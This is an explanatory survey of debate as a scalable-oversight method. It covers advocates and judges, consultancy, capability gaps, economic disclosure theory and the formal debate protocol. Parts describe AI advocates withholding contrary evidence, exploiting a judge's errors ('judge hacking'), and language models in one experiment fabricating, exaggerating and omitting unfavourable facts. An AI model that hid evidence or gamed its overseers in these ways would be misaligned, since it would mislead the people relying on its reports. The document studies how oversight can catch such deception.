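# When a debating advocate can be trusted to reveal information: the role of relative capability

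## Advocates, judges and the kinds of capability gap

In AI safety, debate is an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for rival answers to a question and a judge, usually a person or a weaker AI model, decides which has won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems whose work people cannot check unaided. It is part of scalable oversight, a field that seeks ways to give accurate feedback to a system that knows more or reasons better than its supervisor.

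An advocate argues before a judge and earns a reward when the judge accepts its side. OpenAI's plain-language account of the debate proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. The jury has to decide a matter it cannot settle alone, and the people who could settle it have a stake in the verdict. An AI advocate's stake comes from training, which reinforces whatever won the judge's approval. Saying that an AI advocate wants to win is shorthand for that reward. The judge can learn the truth from an advocate only if telling the truth is a good way to win.

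### A debate from question to verdict

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which judges had to answer questions about long stories they hadn't read. The stories were science fiction, about 27,700 characters long on average. In an invented example, a captain turns her ship back just before it reaches a colony, and the judge must decide why. One answer is that the engine was failing, and the other is that she had learned of a plague in the colony. Early in the story she tells her crew that the engine is failing, but near the end she admits in a letter to her brother that she made up the fault because of the plague. The plague answer is therefore right, and both advocates can know this because they have read the story.

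Under the rules of Michael and colleagues the debate runs like this:

1. The organisers assign one answer to each advocate at random. The judge reads the question and both answers and states a starting probability for each, here about 50/50.
2. Both advocates write opening statements at the same time, neither seeing the other's.
3. The judge comments or asks questions, then each advocate replies in turn. A speech may run to 750 characters, of which at most 250 may be word-for-word quotation. The software highlights genuine quotations, so the judge can trust those words and nothing else in the speech.
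4. After each round the judge restates the probabilities and either ends the debate or pays a small penalty to continue.

The engine advocate opens with the captain's announcement to the crew. The plague advocate quotes the letter. The engine advocate must then explain the letter away, perhaps by suggesting that the captain was lying to her brother. The plague advocate answers with the letter's next line, which does not fit that explanation. The judge stops there, assigning 80% probability to the plague.

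The judge's score is log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. With *p* = 0.8 and *t* = 2, the score is about −0.42; a judge who said 50/50 and stopped immediately would score −1. Because the score is logarithmic, the judge does best on average by reporting honest probabilities. The penalty discourages the judge from getting the whole story out of the advocates piece by piece. Each advocate scores the logarithm of the probability on its own answer, which is −0.32 for the plague side and −2.32 for the engine side, so whatever raises one advocate's score lowers the other's.

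In the main experiment of Michael and colleagues, people played every role, many of them from a university debating team, and the scores only decided their places on a leaderboard. Irving and colleagues intended the verdict to be the training signal for the debating systems. Their game also has simpler payoffs, since one side wins and the other loses. Each system picks its own answer, and both may pick the same one, so the rules don't force either to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, because they want to see whether the honest side beats a determined liar.

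### The same question under consultancy

Consultancy is debate without the opponent. In the version Michael and colleagues introduced, a single advocate argues for one of two answers, with a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong one. The judge still sees both answers, asks questions and chooses when to stop, but does not know whether the advocate is arguing for the correct answer. The length limits are twice those in a debate, so the judge gets as much text per round.

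Suppose the draw assigns the advocate to argue for the engine. It quotes the captain's announcement and then a worried remark by the ship's engineer. The judge asks whether anything in the story casts doubt on the captain's account. The advocate replies with a third genuine quotation and leaves out the letter. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which language models acted as advocates in debates and consultancies. It notes that when no contrary evidence turns up, the judge has a hard time telling whether none exists or the advocate is hiding it. In a debate, the opponent has also read the letter and has a strong incentive to quote it.

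Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that in ordinary use, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy.

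### The hypothesis behind debate

Irving and colleagues base the case for debate on the central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope that two well-trained systems will both settle on telling the truth as convincingly as they can, since an opponent could exploit any falsehood. They call the claim empirical, and it may hold in some settings but not others.

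For the truth to win in this story, the plague advocate has to find the letter and convey its force in a few hundred characters, and the judge has to see that a private confession outweighs a public announcement. A lie survives if any of these steps fails, so whether the hypothesis holds depends partly on the particular advocates and judge. Irving and colleagues proved a strong result for an idealised judge but were openly unsure about human ones. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, so a judge who favours the engine answer may stay with it whatever the letter contains.

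They also could not test the claim where it matters most, on systems that reason better than their judges, because hardly any existed in 2018. They proposed instead to give the advocates a source that the judge cannot see, so that an advantage in knowledge stands in for an advantage in reasoning. Much of the later experimental work relies on the same substitution, even though the difference between the two advantages is large.

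### What "more capable" can mean

"The advocate is more capable than the judge" bundles together several comparisons that can come apart.

The gap discussed so far is an information gap, meaning that the advocates have seen a text the judge has not. Giving the judge the text closes this gap, whatever other differences remain. Khan and colleagues set out to isolate it by withholding the text from judges who were otherwise about as capable as the advocates.

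A skill gap can remain even when the judge reads the whole story. If the story had no letter, the evidence might instead be an entry in the ship's log recording that the engine was repaired on a certain day, and a remark two chapters later implying that the captain made her announcement the day after. The advocates connect the two passages, but the judge does not. Checking that quotations are genuine, the remedy for an information gap, does little here because the judge has to follow an inference to benefit from it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues on similar grounds that an information gap is a poor stand-in for a capability gap, since even a well-informed judge can fall for a lie too sophisticated to follow. Solving a problem and checking a solution are also different skills. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger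 Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired judges with advocates that were better at solving in every case, but a critic (an advocate whose task is to assess another model's answer) helped only where it was also better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

An advocate can be more persuasive without having more facts or drawing better inferences. The engine advocate might present the announcement as settled before the other side has argued its case, or call the supposed fault "a documented propulsion failure". Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, came close to varying persuasive skill alone. They kept the evidence of four detective stories fixed and rewrote one side's speeches with devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies. The rewrites moved human verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side,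 whether it was right or wrong. The experiment did not perfectly isolate persuasive skill, because the padded speeches also included an extra supporting reason and the researchers kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge.

The comparison between the advocate and its opponent doesn't involve the judge. If the plague advocate had skimmed the last chapter and missed the letter, the engine answer would probably win instead, even with the same judge and the same engine advocate. Debate relies on the opponent to do what the judge cannot, so the outcome can depend on the difference in capability between the two advocates even when both are far more capable than the judge. The 2018 proposal tries to keep that difference small by training the system against itself.

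The last kind of gap is in the advocate's model of the judge, which is its ability to predict which arguments this judge will accept. Suppose two advocates match in knowledge, reasoning and eloquence, but one has watched the judge decide fifty earlier cases and noticed that she trusts official announcements and tires of long inferences. That advocate can choose its arguments accordingly. Khan and colleagues produced a small version of this difference. Their advocates wrote several drafts of each speech, and a separate model picked the one it rated most persuasive. Judge accuracy fell when the model picking the drafts was not the model judging the debate. Predicting the judge well can therefore help honest advocates as well as dishonest ones, though an advocate can also use it to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

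These comparisons are hard to separate in real models, because a model that reasons better usually also knows more and writes more persuasively. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) do not try to separate them. They choose advocates that score higher than their AI judges on general benchmarks, reasoning that future systems will exceed people in many ways at once. This means nobody can tell which difference produced a given result.

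Jiang and colleagues give each party a single capability number, κ, where a higher κ means the party answers more accurately when working alone. They prove that if hearing two advisers never harms the judge under any form of exchange, and helps under at least one, the judge's κ must be lower than the better adviser's. This gap is a necessary condition, so it does not by itself guarantee any benefit. Because κ is defined by solo accuracy, it does not measure eloquence or knowledge of the judge, which are the qualities that make an advocate dangerous.

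### Judge accuracy and what to compare it with

An advocate reliably reveals information if the judge is right more often with the advocate than without it, and if this stays true as the advocate gets better at winning. The second condition matters because training makes advocates better at winning. A protocol that informs the judge only while the advocates are mediocre will stop working as training succeeds.

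The usual measure is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the verdict is correct. For debate, Khan and colleagues compute it from matches between two copies of the same model, so that neither side is the stronger arguer. For consultancy they average over the two possible assignments. Let *c* be the chance that the judge accepts the advocate's answer when it is correct, and *w* the chance when it is wrong. Then

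judge accuracy = ½*c* + ½(1 − *w*) = ½ + ½(*c* − *w*).

An advocate so persuasive that the judge always agrees has *c* = *w* = 1, which leaves the judge's accuracy at 50%. Persuasion helps the judge only if it raises *c* more than *w*. The difference *c* − *w* is also how much the advocate gains from being on the true side, so in this set-up that gain and the judge's accuracy rise and fall together. Likewise, in a debate between equal copies, the true side wins exactly as often as the judge is right.

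A judge's accuracy after a debate is hard to interpret without knowing how accurate the judge was alone. When the questions are about a story the judge hasn't read, the judge starts close to chance. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55%. On questions of fact, the judge may already know the answer. In the study by Carro and colleagues, one AI judge was right 79% of the time after reading debates, while the human judges were right only 58% of the time. But the AI judge had started at 85% and the people at 41%. The people were therefore more accurate after the debates, and the AI judge was, if anything, less accurate, though its drop was not statistically significant. A supervisor who saw only the final figures would conclude that the debates had helped the AI judge more.

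Researchers get the solo figure either by asking the same judge before and after, as Carro and colleagues did, or by running a separate condition in which the judge simply answers. Other comparisons isolate other things:

| What the judge gets | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The question and both answers | What the judge knows or can guess alone |
| The source text as well, but no advocate | Roughly the best to hope for when the only gap is information |
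| One advocate with a randomly assigned side (consultancy) | What an opponent adds when the lone advocate is wrong half the time |
| Speeches for both sides, written without any reply to each other (double consultancy) | What refutation adds beyond hearing both cases |
| One advocate who argues for the answer it believes (open consultancy) | What an opponent adds when nobody has to lie |

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) introduced double consultancy. It matters to the 2018 hypothesis because a debate could beat ordinary consultancy merely by letting the judge hear both sides, even if neither advocate refutes anything.

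Ordinary consultancy is the easiest of these to beat. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) call it a probably weak baseline because its rules make the advocate argue for the wrong answer half the time. Open consultancy is fairer, but a judge's overall accuracy can be misleading. If an advocate picks the right answer nine times in ten, a judge who always agrees scores 90% without catching any errors. Kenton and colleagues therefore also report accuracy on only the questions where the advocate chose wrongly, since those are the ones where an overseer has something to correct.

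## When self-interest makes an advocate disclose what it knows

In a consultancy, the judge cannot tell whether contrary evidence doesn't exist or the advocate is withholding it. Buyers have the same problem with sellers, and economists have studied it for decades. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of projected lifetime costs that favours one model. Even if every figure on the chart is right, the customer doesn't know what the salesman's other charts show.

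Much of this literature assumes that the advocate makes only verifiable statements, which may leave things out but cannot be false without the judge catching it. On that assumption, an advocate with no opponent and no preference for honesty can end up disclosing everything it knows, but only if the judge already knows quite a lot.

### How silence gives an advocate away

Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) made the argument economists call unravelling. Suppose a product's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The advocate knows the number, but the judge does not. The advocate's reward rises with the judge's estimate of the quality. The advocate can show a certificate stating the exact quality or stay silent, but it cannot forge a certificate.

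If the judge at first takes silence to mean average quality, 0.5, every advocate whose product is better than 0.5 shows its certificate. The advocates who stay silent then all have products below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. A judge who notices this lowers the estimate to 0.25, so advocates with products between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain by disclosing too. The average quality of the undisclosed products drops to 0.125, and the same reasoning applies again. The process stops only when the judge takes silence to mean a quality of 0 and every advocate with a better product has disclosed.

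The formal models also allow vague statements. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lets the advocate name any set of qualities that contains the true one, such as "at least 0.6". A sceptical judge takes that to mean exactly 0.6. The paper separates two claims in the classical result. The first is that full disclosure is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone, because a judge who assumes the worst leaves the advocate nothing to gain by concealing. The second is that full disclosure is the only equilibrium outcome, because in any group of qualities that the judge cannot tell apart, the advocate with the best one would do better by revealing it.

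### What the judge has to know

Unravelling requires the judge to know which outcome the advocate wants, what the advocate could have shown, and that the advocate is informed.

Take the last of these. Dye (1985) studied an advocate who might have no evidence to show. Suppose that in the example the advocate has no certificate and no idea of the quality with probability one half, and has no way to prove its ignorance. If informed advocates conceal everything below some threshold *t*, silence comes from two groups: the uninformed, whose products average 0.5, and the concealers, whose products average *t*/2. The judge's best estimate after silence is

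(½ · ½ + ½*t* · *t*/2) / (½ + ½*t*).

An advocate exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between showing *t* and staying silent, so this estimate has to equal *t*. That gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, and *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414. Informed advocates hide everything below that, because their silence looks the same as the silence of advocates who know nothing.

If the advocate is uninformed with probability *q*, the same steps give *t* = √*q* / (1 + √*q*). Because of the square root, even a small chance that the advocate knows nothing lets it hide a much larger share of products. With a 1% chance it can hide the worst 9%, and with a 10% chance the worst 24%.

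A payoff penalty for disclosing has a similar effect. If showing the certificate reduces the advocate's payoff by 0.1, the advocate discloses only when the gain over silence more than offsets that loss, which puts the threshold at 0.2. A limit on speech length works like such a penalty, since a sentence about one fact leaves less room for others.

A naive judge draws no inference from silence and still assumes an undisclosed value is average, so the advocate conceals any value below 0.5.

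| Case | Advocate conceals quality below | Judge's estimate after silence | True average behind silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed advocate, sceptical judge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Advocate uninformed half the time, sceptical judge | 0.414 | 0.414 | 0.414 |
| Disclosure costs 0.1, sceptical judge | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Informed advocate, naive judge | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The sceptical judge sometimes lacks information but interprets silence correctly on average. Only the naive judge systematically overrates the products that advocates stay quiet about.

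The direction of the advocate's interest matters because not everyone gains from standing out. In one example from Ali and colleagues, a buyer can prove how much a good is worth to her before a monopolist names a price. If she proves that it is worth 80, the monopolist charges 80 and she gains nothing. The unravelling argument does not apply in settings like this, and they show that the equilibria range from full disclosure to none. An AI advocate that earns more when the judge is readier to accept its side is more like the seller than the buyer, so this obstacle is a minor one for debate.

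The judge also has to know what the advocate could have shown, which is a bigger obstacle. In the story of the captain who turned her ship back, the software guarantees every quotation, so an advocate can prove that the letter exists, but it cannot prove by quotation that the story contains no contrary passage. A lone advocate arguing for the true answer therefore cannot show that it is holding nothing back, and its silence about contrary evidence looks just like a liar's. A judge who treated that silence as damning would punish both. Unravelling could start again if the judge knew enough to ask a narrow question, such as whether the captain ever wrote privately about her decision, and if the advocate could prove the honest answer. But a judge who has not read the story has little idea which question to ask.

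### Verdicts of yes or no

The seller in the example gains from every small rise in the judge's estimate, but debate judges usually pick one of two answers, which weakens the pressure to disclose. Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, show that when the judge has a finite number of possible decisions, the advocate may withhold some of what it knows even if it is fully informed and the judge is fully rational.

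Suppose the judge will accept the product only if its expected quality is at least 0.6, and the advocate cares only about acceptance. Whenever the quality is 0.2 or more, the advocate truthfully says "at least 0.2". The average quality between 0.2 and 1 is 0.6, so the judge accepts. An advocate whose product has quality 0.9 could prove it, but has no reason to because the judge already accepts. Since high-quality products are not disclosed as such, the judge also accepts products with quality between 0.2 and 0.6, which it would reject if it knew their quality.

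Titova and Zhang prove that an outcome with no randomness is an equilibrium if it meets two conditions. The advocate must do at least as well at every quality as it would by proving the quality outright, and each decision must be the judge's best one given what the judge can infer. Both conditions hold here. The judge decides correctly when the quality is below 0.2 or above 0.6, which is 60% of the time. A judge with no advocate would reject everything, since the average quality is 0.5, and would also be right 60% of the time. The advocate therefore does not improve the judge's accuracy, even though it tells the truth in every case.

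Full disclosure is also an equilibrium of this game. It arises if the judge responds to any vague statement by assuming the lowest quality consistent with it, so that the judge accepts only if the advocate proves that quality is at least 0.6. A court would call this a burden of proof. Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on whether the judge insists on such proof, and the advocate has good reason to prefer a judge who doesn't.

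### Statements that nobody can check

The argument fails sooner when the judge cannot verify statements. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this case, which economists call cheap talk, where statements also have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. If the seller's certificates were mere assertions, every seller would assert a quality of 1, so the judge would learn nothing from them and ignore them all.

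Cheap talk can carry some information if the two parties want nearly the same thing. In Crawford and Sobel's best-known example, the advocate wants the judge's estimate to exceed the true quality by a fixed amount *b*, and dislikes missing that target in either direction. With *b* = 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages. The advocate in effect says "low" when the quality is below 0.3 and "high" otherwise, and the judge estimates 0.15 or 0.65. An advocate at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to misreport. As *b* grows, the messages get coarser, and once *b* reaches 0.25 the advocate conveys nothing.

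An advocate rewarded only for winning shares no such common interest with the judge. The judge can learn only from statements that it or another participant can check.

### What an opponent adds

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a judge who is strategically sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and the parties' preferences may not need competition, because unravelling already leads the parties to disclose. If the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough.

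Suppose a manufacturer and a retailer both know a product's quality and want the judge's estimate of it to be high. If the judge is naive and assumes a quality of 0.5 when nobody discloses it, both will conceal a quality of 0.3. Adding a hundred more parties with the same interest would not change this, because they would conceal it too.

If a rival who wants a low estimate replaces the retailer, the rival shows the certificate when the quality is 0.3, and the manufacturer shows it when the quality is 0.7. The naive judge learns the exact quality every time, without understanding anybody's motives or drawing any inference from silence. Milgrom and Roberts identify this as a case in which sufficiently opposed interests reduce or even remove the judge's need for sophistication and prior knowledge. It is the most encouraging result in this literature for debate, where the judge is assumed to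 be the weakest party.

Suppose the judge is about to make a different decision from the one the full facts would support. A party that prefers the supported decision, knows the facts and can prove them gains by producing them, which prevents the mistake. When the parties' interests are opposed, one of them always has this motive, because an error that favours one side hurts the other. Milgrom and Roberts find a similar benefit when the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare. The right decision is then the one that serves the parties best, so any other decision gives at least one of them a reason to object.

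Opposing interests give the side that a mistake would hurt a motive to correct it, but that side must also have the evidence. Suppose the manufacturer and the rival each know the quality half the time, independently of each other. At least one of them knows it 75% of the time, but the judge learns it only 50% of the time. When the quality is above 0.5, the manufacturer discloses it if it can and the rival keeps quiet. Below 0.5, the rival discloses it if it can and the manufacturer keeps quiet. In a quarter of all cases, then, the only side that knows the quality profits from hiding it. A more sophisticated judge could not do better, because silence from both sides is equally likely whether the quality is high or low. The rival still helps a good deal, since with the manufacturer alone a sophisticated judge would learn the quality only 29% of the time.

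The advocates must also have opposing interests in whether the truth comes out. If the captain in the story had turned back for some third reason, and the judge could choose only between the engine and the plague, neither advocate would gain by revealing that reason.

### Paying advocates to look for evidence

The advocates discussed so far already had their information, but usually someone has to find it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argued in *Advocates* that partisans can be cheaper to motivate to do this than a neutral investigator. Their argument concerns rewards that depend on the decision rather than on the evidence produced. An AI debater whose reward depends on the verdict is rewarded in this way.

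In a simplified version, a search for evidence on either side costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. Evidence on one side alone moves the decision toward that side, while evidence on both sides or neither leaves it unchanged. Suppose the employer pays a single investigator whenever the decision moves. Searching one side earns the payment with probability *x*, and searching both earns it with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*). The second search therefore raises the probability of payment by *x*(1 − 2*x*), which falls to zero as *x* approaches one half, because the second discovery may cancel the first. An investigator who found evidence on both sides would also gain by concealing the evidence for one of them.

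Two advocates, each paid only when the decision goes their way, do not have this problem. Searching raises an advocate's chance of being paid by *x*(1 − *x*). With *x* = 0.4, the increase is 0.24, compared with 0.08 for the single investigator's second search, so the employer can motivate an advocate with a third of the bonus the investigator would need. The employer expects to pay the two advocates 2*K* in total, which just covers their costs, compared with 6*K* for the single investigator.

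The drawback of this arrangement is that each advocate will withhold anything it finds that helps the other side, so the employer relies on the other side to find it independently.

### Competing persuaders

In a related body of work, advocates choose what evidence to produce. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's (2011) model of Bayesian persuasion, the advocate designs an investigation before knowing what it will find, and the judge sees both the design and the result.

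In the standard example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant who is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor designs an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. After an incriminating result, the probability of guilt is exactly one half, so the judge convicts. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, knowing that only 30% are guilty, and is right 70% of the time, the same as a judge who acquitted everyone.

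Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, add opponents whose gains offset each other's losses. Any advocate can commission an investigation that reveals the truth, so each side can guarantee itself at least what it would get under full revelation. Because their payoffs always add up to the same total, neither side can get more than that in equilibrium. But almost any uncertain belief the judge might hold gives one side more than full revelation would. If the judge thinks guilt is 50% likely, conviction is certain, so the defence would prefer a decisive test, which would acquit half the time. If the judge thinks guilt is 30% likely, acquittal is certain, so the prosecutor would prefer the test. Ravindran and Cui show that whenever the truth is not fully revealed, at least one side can use very strong evidence to move the judge's belief to where that side has the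 advantage, so partial revelation is not an equilibrium.

With two possible states of the world, the judge provably learns the truth in every equilibrium unless all the advocates are indifferent to everything the judge might learn. With more states and a finite number of decisions to choose from, the judge typically learns enough to decide correctly.

The exception is narrow but easy to create by accident. It arises when each advocate's payoff is a linear function of the judge's belief. A rational judge's belief after seeing the evidence equals, on average, the belief beforehand, so an advocate rewarded with the judge's stated probability for its side would expect the same reward from any investigation, however informative. Scoring a debate this way would remove the incentive that the theorem depends on, at least for advocates who choose their evidence without knowing how it will turn out.

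The model makes strong assumptions about what each side can show. Ravindran and Cui report that their result fails if the advocates can choose only from a very limited set of investigations, and that competition can then even leave the judge with less information. They also cite models in which each advocate can reveal only its own part of the truth and the unique equilibrium is not fully revealing. A version of the result still holds if each advocate has one imperfect test that it can repeat as often as it likes, which suggests that imperfect evidence is enough if there is plenty of it.

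*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that additional advocates can also leave a judge worse off when disclosing verifiable evidence is costly. Each advocate expects the others' evidence to move the judge towards the truth anyway, so its own disclosure has less effect and it may choose not to disclose. When concealment or falsification is costly instead, the same expectation encourages candour, because an advocate gains less from a lie that others will partly undo.

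Advocates can also compete for the judge's attention. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) considers a judge who can limit how much advice to take and choose whom to hear. With as few as two advocates, the judge learns everything relevant to the decision in every equilibrium. This result assumes that the advocates are unsure of one another's preferences and that each has some chance of wanting exactly what the judge wants.

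### Many AI advisers with different interests

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends this line of work to a user, Alice, who consults several AI models, none of which shares her goals. She must choose an action *a* without knowing the state of the world *y*. The models have information she lacks. Each provider fixes its model's behaviour in advance, as a company does when it releases a model, and Alice then talks to all the models.

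The interests of the models need not be opposed. Collina and colleagues require only that some weighted mixture of the models' utility functions *U*ᵢ comes close to Alice's own utility function *u*:

|Σ *w*ᵢ*U*ᵢ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε* for every action and state,

where the weights *w*ᵢ are not negative and add up to at most one, *c* is a constant, and *ε* is the permitted error.

Their example is a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's utility equals the doctor's, which depends on how good the treatment is, plus a bonus *b* if she prescribes its sponsor's drug. If *k* companies take part and the doctor always prescribes one of their drugs, exactly one model gets the bonus. The average of the models' utilities is then the doctor's utility plus *b*/*k* whichever drug she picks, so the models' biases cancel out.

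Competition can then serve Alice about as well as a perfectly aligned model would. Suppose any one model could lead her to her best action by disclosing everything it knows, whatever the others did. In equilibrium, each provider does at least as well as it would by switching to full disclosure. Adding up these inequalities with the weights *w*ᵢ shows that Alice also does at least as well as she would under full disclosure, to within 2*ε*. Milgrom and Roberts's argument works the same way, but with a single party that the error would hurt instead of a weighted group of models.

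Collina and colleagues prove two further results for less demanding settings. In the first, the user does not strategise. She truthfully reports her current expectations during the conversation, then chooses with some randomness, favouring better actions. She still does nearly as well as she would with an aligned model, provided that such a model could have taught her roughly what each action is worth. In the second, Alice tests every model and then uses only the best one. The guarantee then needs no assumption about how information is distributed, because the providers compete to be chosen.

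To see how often the mixture condition holds, the researchers wrote a prompt to stand in for a person's values and had a language model rephrase it 100 times. Each version was then used to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best mixture of the versions matched the original much better than any single version did, but this test was favorable because every version was a rephrasing of the target. Two other tests used targets from people. In one, 100 variations of a prompt were used to rate films, and the best mixture came closer to the average human rating than any single variation did. In the other, which used real opinion polls, mixtures of different language models' answers approximated individual people's answers better than any single model's did.

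The condition fails when the advisers share a bias. If a cheap generic drug has no sponsor, every model in the doctor's example favours branded drugs, and averaging their advice doesn't remove that bias. Models trained by similar methods on similar human ratings could easily share a preference for sounding confident or for pleasing the user. Collina and colleagues suggest that independent training errors would scatter around the user's goals and cancel out in a large enough market, but errors that all the models share would not cancel. A strict debate is less vulnerable to shared bias because its rules give the two advocates opposing rewards, however similar their training was.

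### How people and language models respond to silence

All the single-advocate results depend on the judge drawing the right conclusion from an advocate's silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a simple laboratory game. The advocates behaved roughly as the theory predicts, disclosing favourable information and withholding unfavourable information. Contrary to the theory, many judges were not sceptical enough about what they weren't told, and their stated beliefs showed the same error as their decisions. How much the advocates withheld varied with what they expected the judges to do, and those expectations were accurate on average.

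The researchers found this lack of scepticism without repeated feedback. This fits the unravelling argument, which can also describe a judge learning from experience. A judge who treats silence as 0.5 and then discovers that the hidden products averaged 0.25 has a reason to lower that estimate. But somebody has to reveal the true qualities afterwards, and people turn to scalable oversight when they cannot easily find out the truth later.

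Language models have also played both roles. In a game from *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), an advocate describes a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car to a judge. The advocate knows 12 or 24 attributes. The judge can check half of them, but can make only a few checks. Each explicit claim reduces the advocate's payoff, and each check reduces the judge's. The advocate incurs a heavy penalty if a check exposes a false claim. The judge then estimates all the attributes. Five models from late 2025 or earlier took turns in each role.

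To isolate the effect of verification, the researchers varied the rules for one pairing, with Grok 4.1 Fast as the advocate and GPT-5 mini as the judge. When claims were free and unchecked, a condition known as cheap talk, the advocate fabricated and exaggerated far more. When the judge automatically saw the true value of anything the advocate disclosed, fabrication largely disappeared, but the advocate switched to omitting unfavourable information. The judge's estimates were most accurate under automatic verification and least accurate under cheap talk. This ordering matches the theory, but guaranteeing that disclosures were true did not lead the advocate to disclose everything.

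The judges' treatment of omissions may help explain why advocates get away with them. In the 24-attribute game, the advocates left out between 50% and 77% of the attributes, weighted by importance to the advocate. Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below the prior average the judges set their estimates of the omitted attributes. For three of the models the gap was almost exactly zero, so they were treating omitted attributes as average, as the naive judge does. This could be reasonable, because claims cost money in this game and an advocate might leave out a good attribute to save the fee.

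Mahmud and colleagues also conclude that better advocates are mostly worse judges. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the two highest-scoring advocates but the second-worst judge, while Gemini 3 Flash was the weakest advocate and nearly the best judge. Five models are weak evidence for a general rule, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles.

As an advocate, GPT-4.1 mini fabricated and exaggerated nothing and still averaged a score of 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the best advocates, so dishonesty raised the others' scores only slightly, if at all. As a judge, it came last by a wide margin because it spent more than twice as much on checks as any other model, although its estimates were about as accurate as the other models'.

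A judge can easily get better at deciding what to check. The researchers gave Grok 4.1 Fast instructions that included statistics on which kinds of claim the tournament's most successful judges checked and how much they spent. In the 24-attribute game, its checking costs fell by about 19% with no loss of accuracy, and its worst-case shortfall against the tournament's best judge shrank by about 24%.

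## The idealised debate protocol and what it assumes

When advocates have opposing interests and can prove what they know, even a naive judge learns the truth. But many important claims are too large for a judge to check, however much evidence the advocates supply. In theory, two advocates can solve this by narrowing their disagreement to a point small enough for the judge to check.

### A disputed sum

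Suppose a judge needs the sum of a list of 1,048,576 whole numbers. The judge can add two numbers and look up any entry, but has no time to add up the whole list. One advocate, the claimant, states a total. The other, the challenger, says that the total is wrong. The debate then runs like this:

1. The claimant states the sum of each half of the list.
2. The judge checks that the two sums add up to the stated total. If they don't, the claimant loses.
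3. The challenger names the half whose sum it disputes.
4. The claimant splits that half in two, and the procedure repeats.

Because 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, a single number remains after 20 splits. The judge looks it up, and the claimant wins if it stated that number correctly.

If the claimant overstates the total by 7, its two half-sums must add up to that false total, so at least one is also false. The same holds at every later split, so a challenger that always picks a false sum ends at an entry the claimant has misstated. If the total is correct, the claimant can give true sums throughout, and the final look-up will confirm its answer whichever halves the challenger picks. The judge does 20 additions and one look-up instead of a million additions, and doubling the list adds only one more split.

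Greater intelligence doesn't help a lying claimant here, because the claimant must still state either two sums that don't add up or at least one that is false. The challenger must know which sum is false. Without a challenger, the judge would have to choose halves at random, and would catch a claimant who had misstated a single entry only about once in a million debates.

Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting the primes below a very large number. The claimant states how many primes lie in each half of the range, and at the end the judge checks whether one number is prime.

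### From a sum to a game tree

Most questions don't split as neatly as a sum, but the same idea applies. The claimant and challenger take turns making statements, starting with the claimant, and then the judge reads the exchange and decides. The possible exchanges form a tree. The claimant's answer is right if the claimant can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each possible reply, so that the judge accepts every exchange that could result.

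The whole tree is far too big to read, but the advocates show the judge only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on every possible continuation, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about which opening was better, and a novice can count the final score.

Complexity theory makes this precise. The judge is an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The problems such a judge can solve depend on how many statements it hears:

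| Statements heard | The answer to question *q* is yes if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | *H*(*q*) accepts | P |
| One, from the claimant | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*) accept | NP |
| Two, one from each side | some *x* makes *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) accept for every *y* | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number, alternating | the claimant can force *H* to accept | PSPACE |

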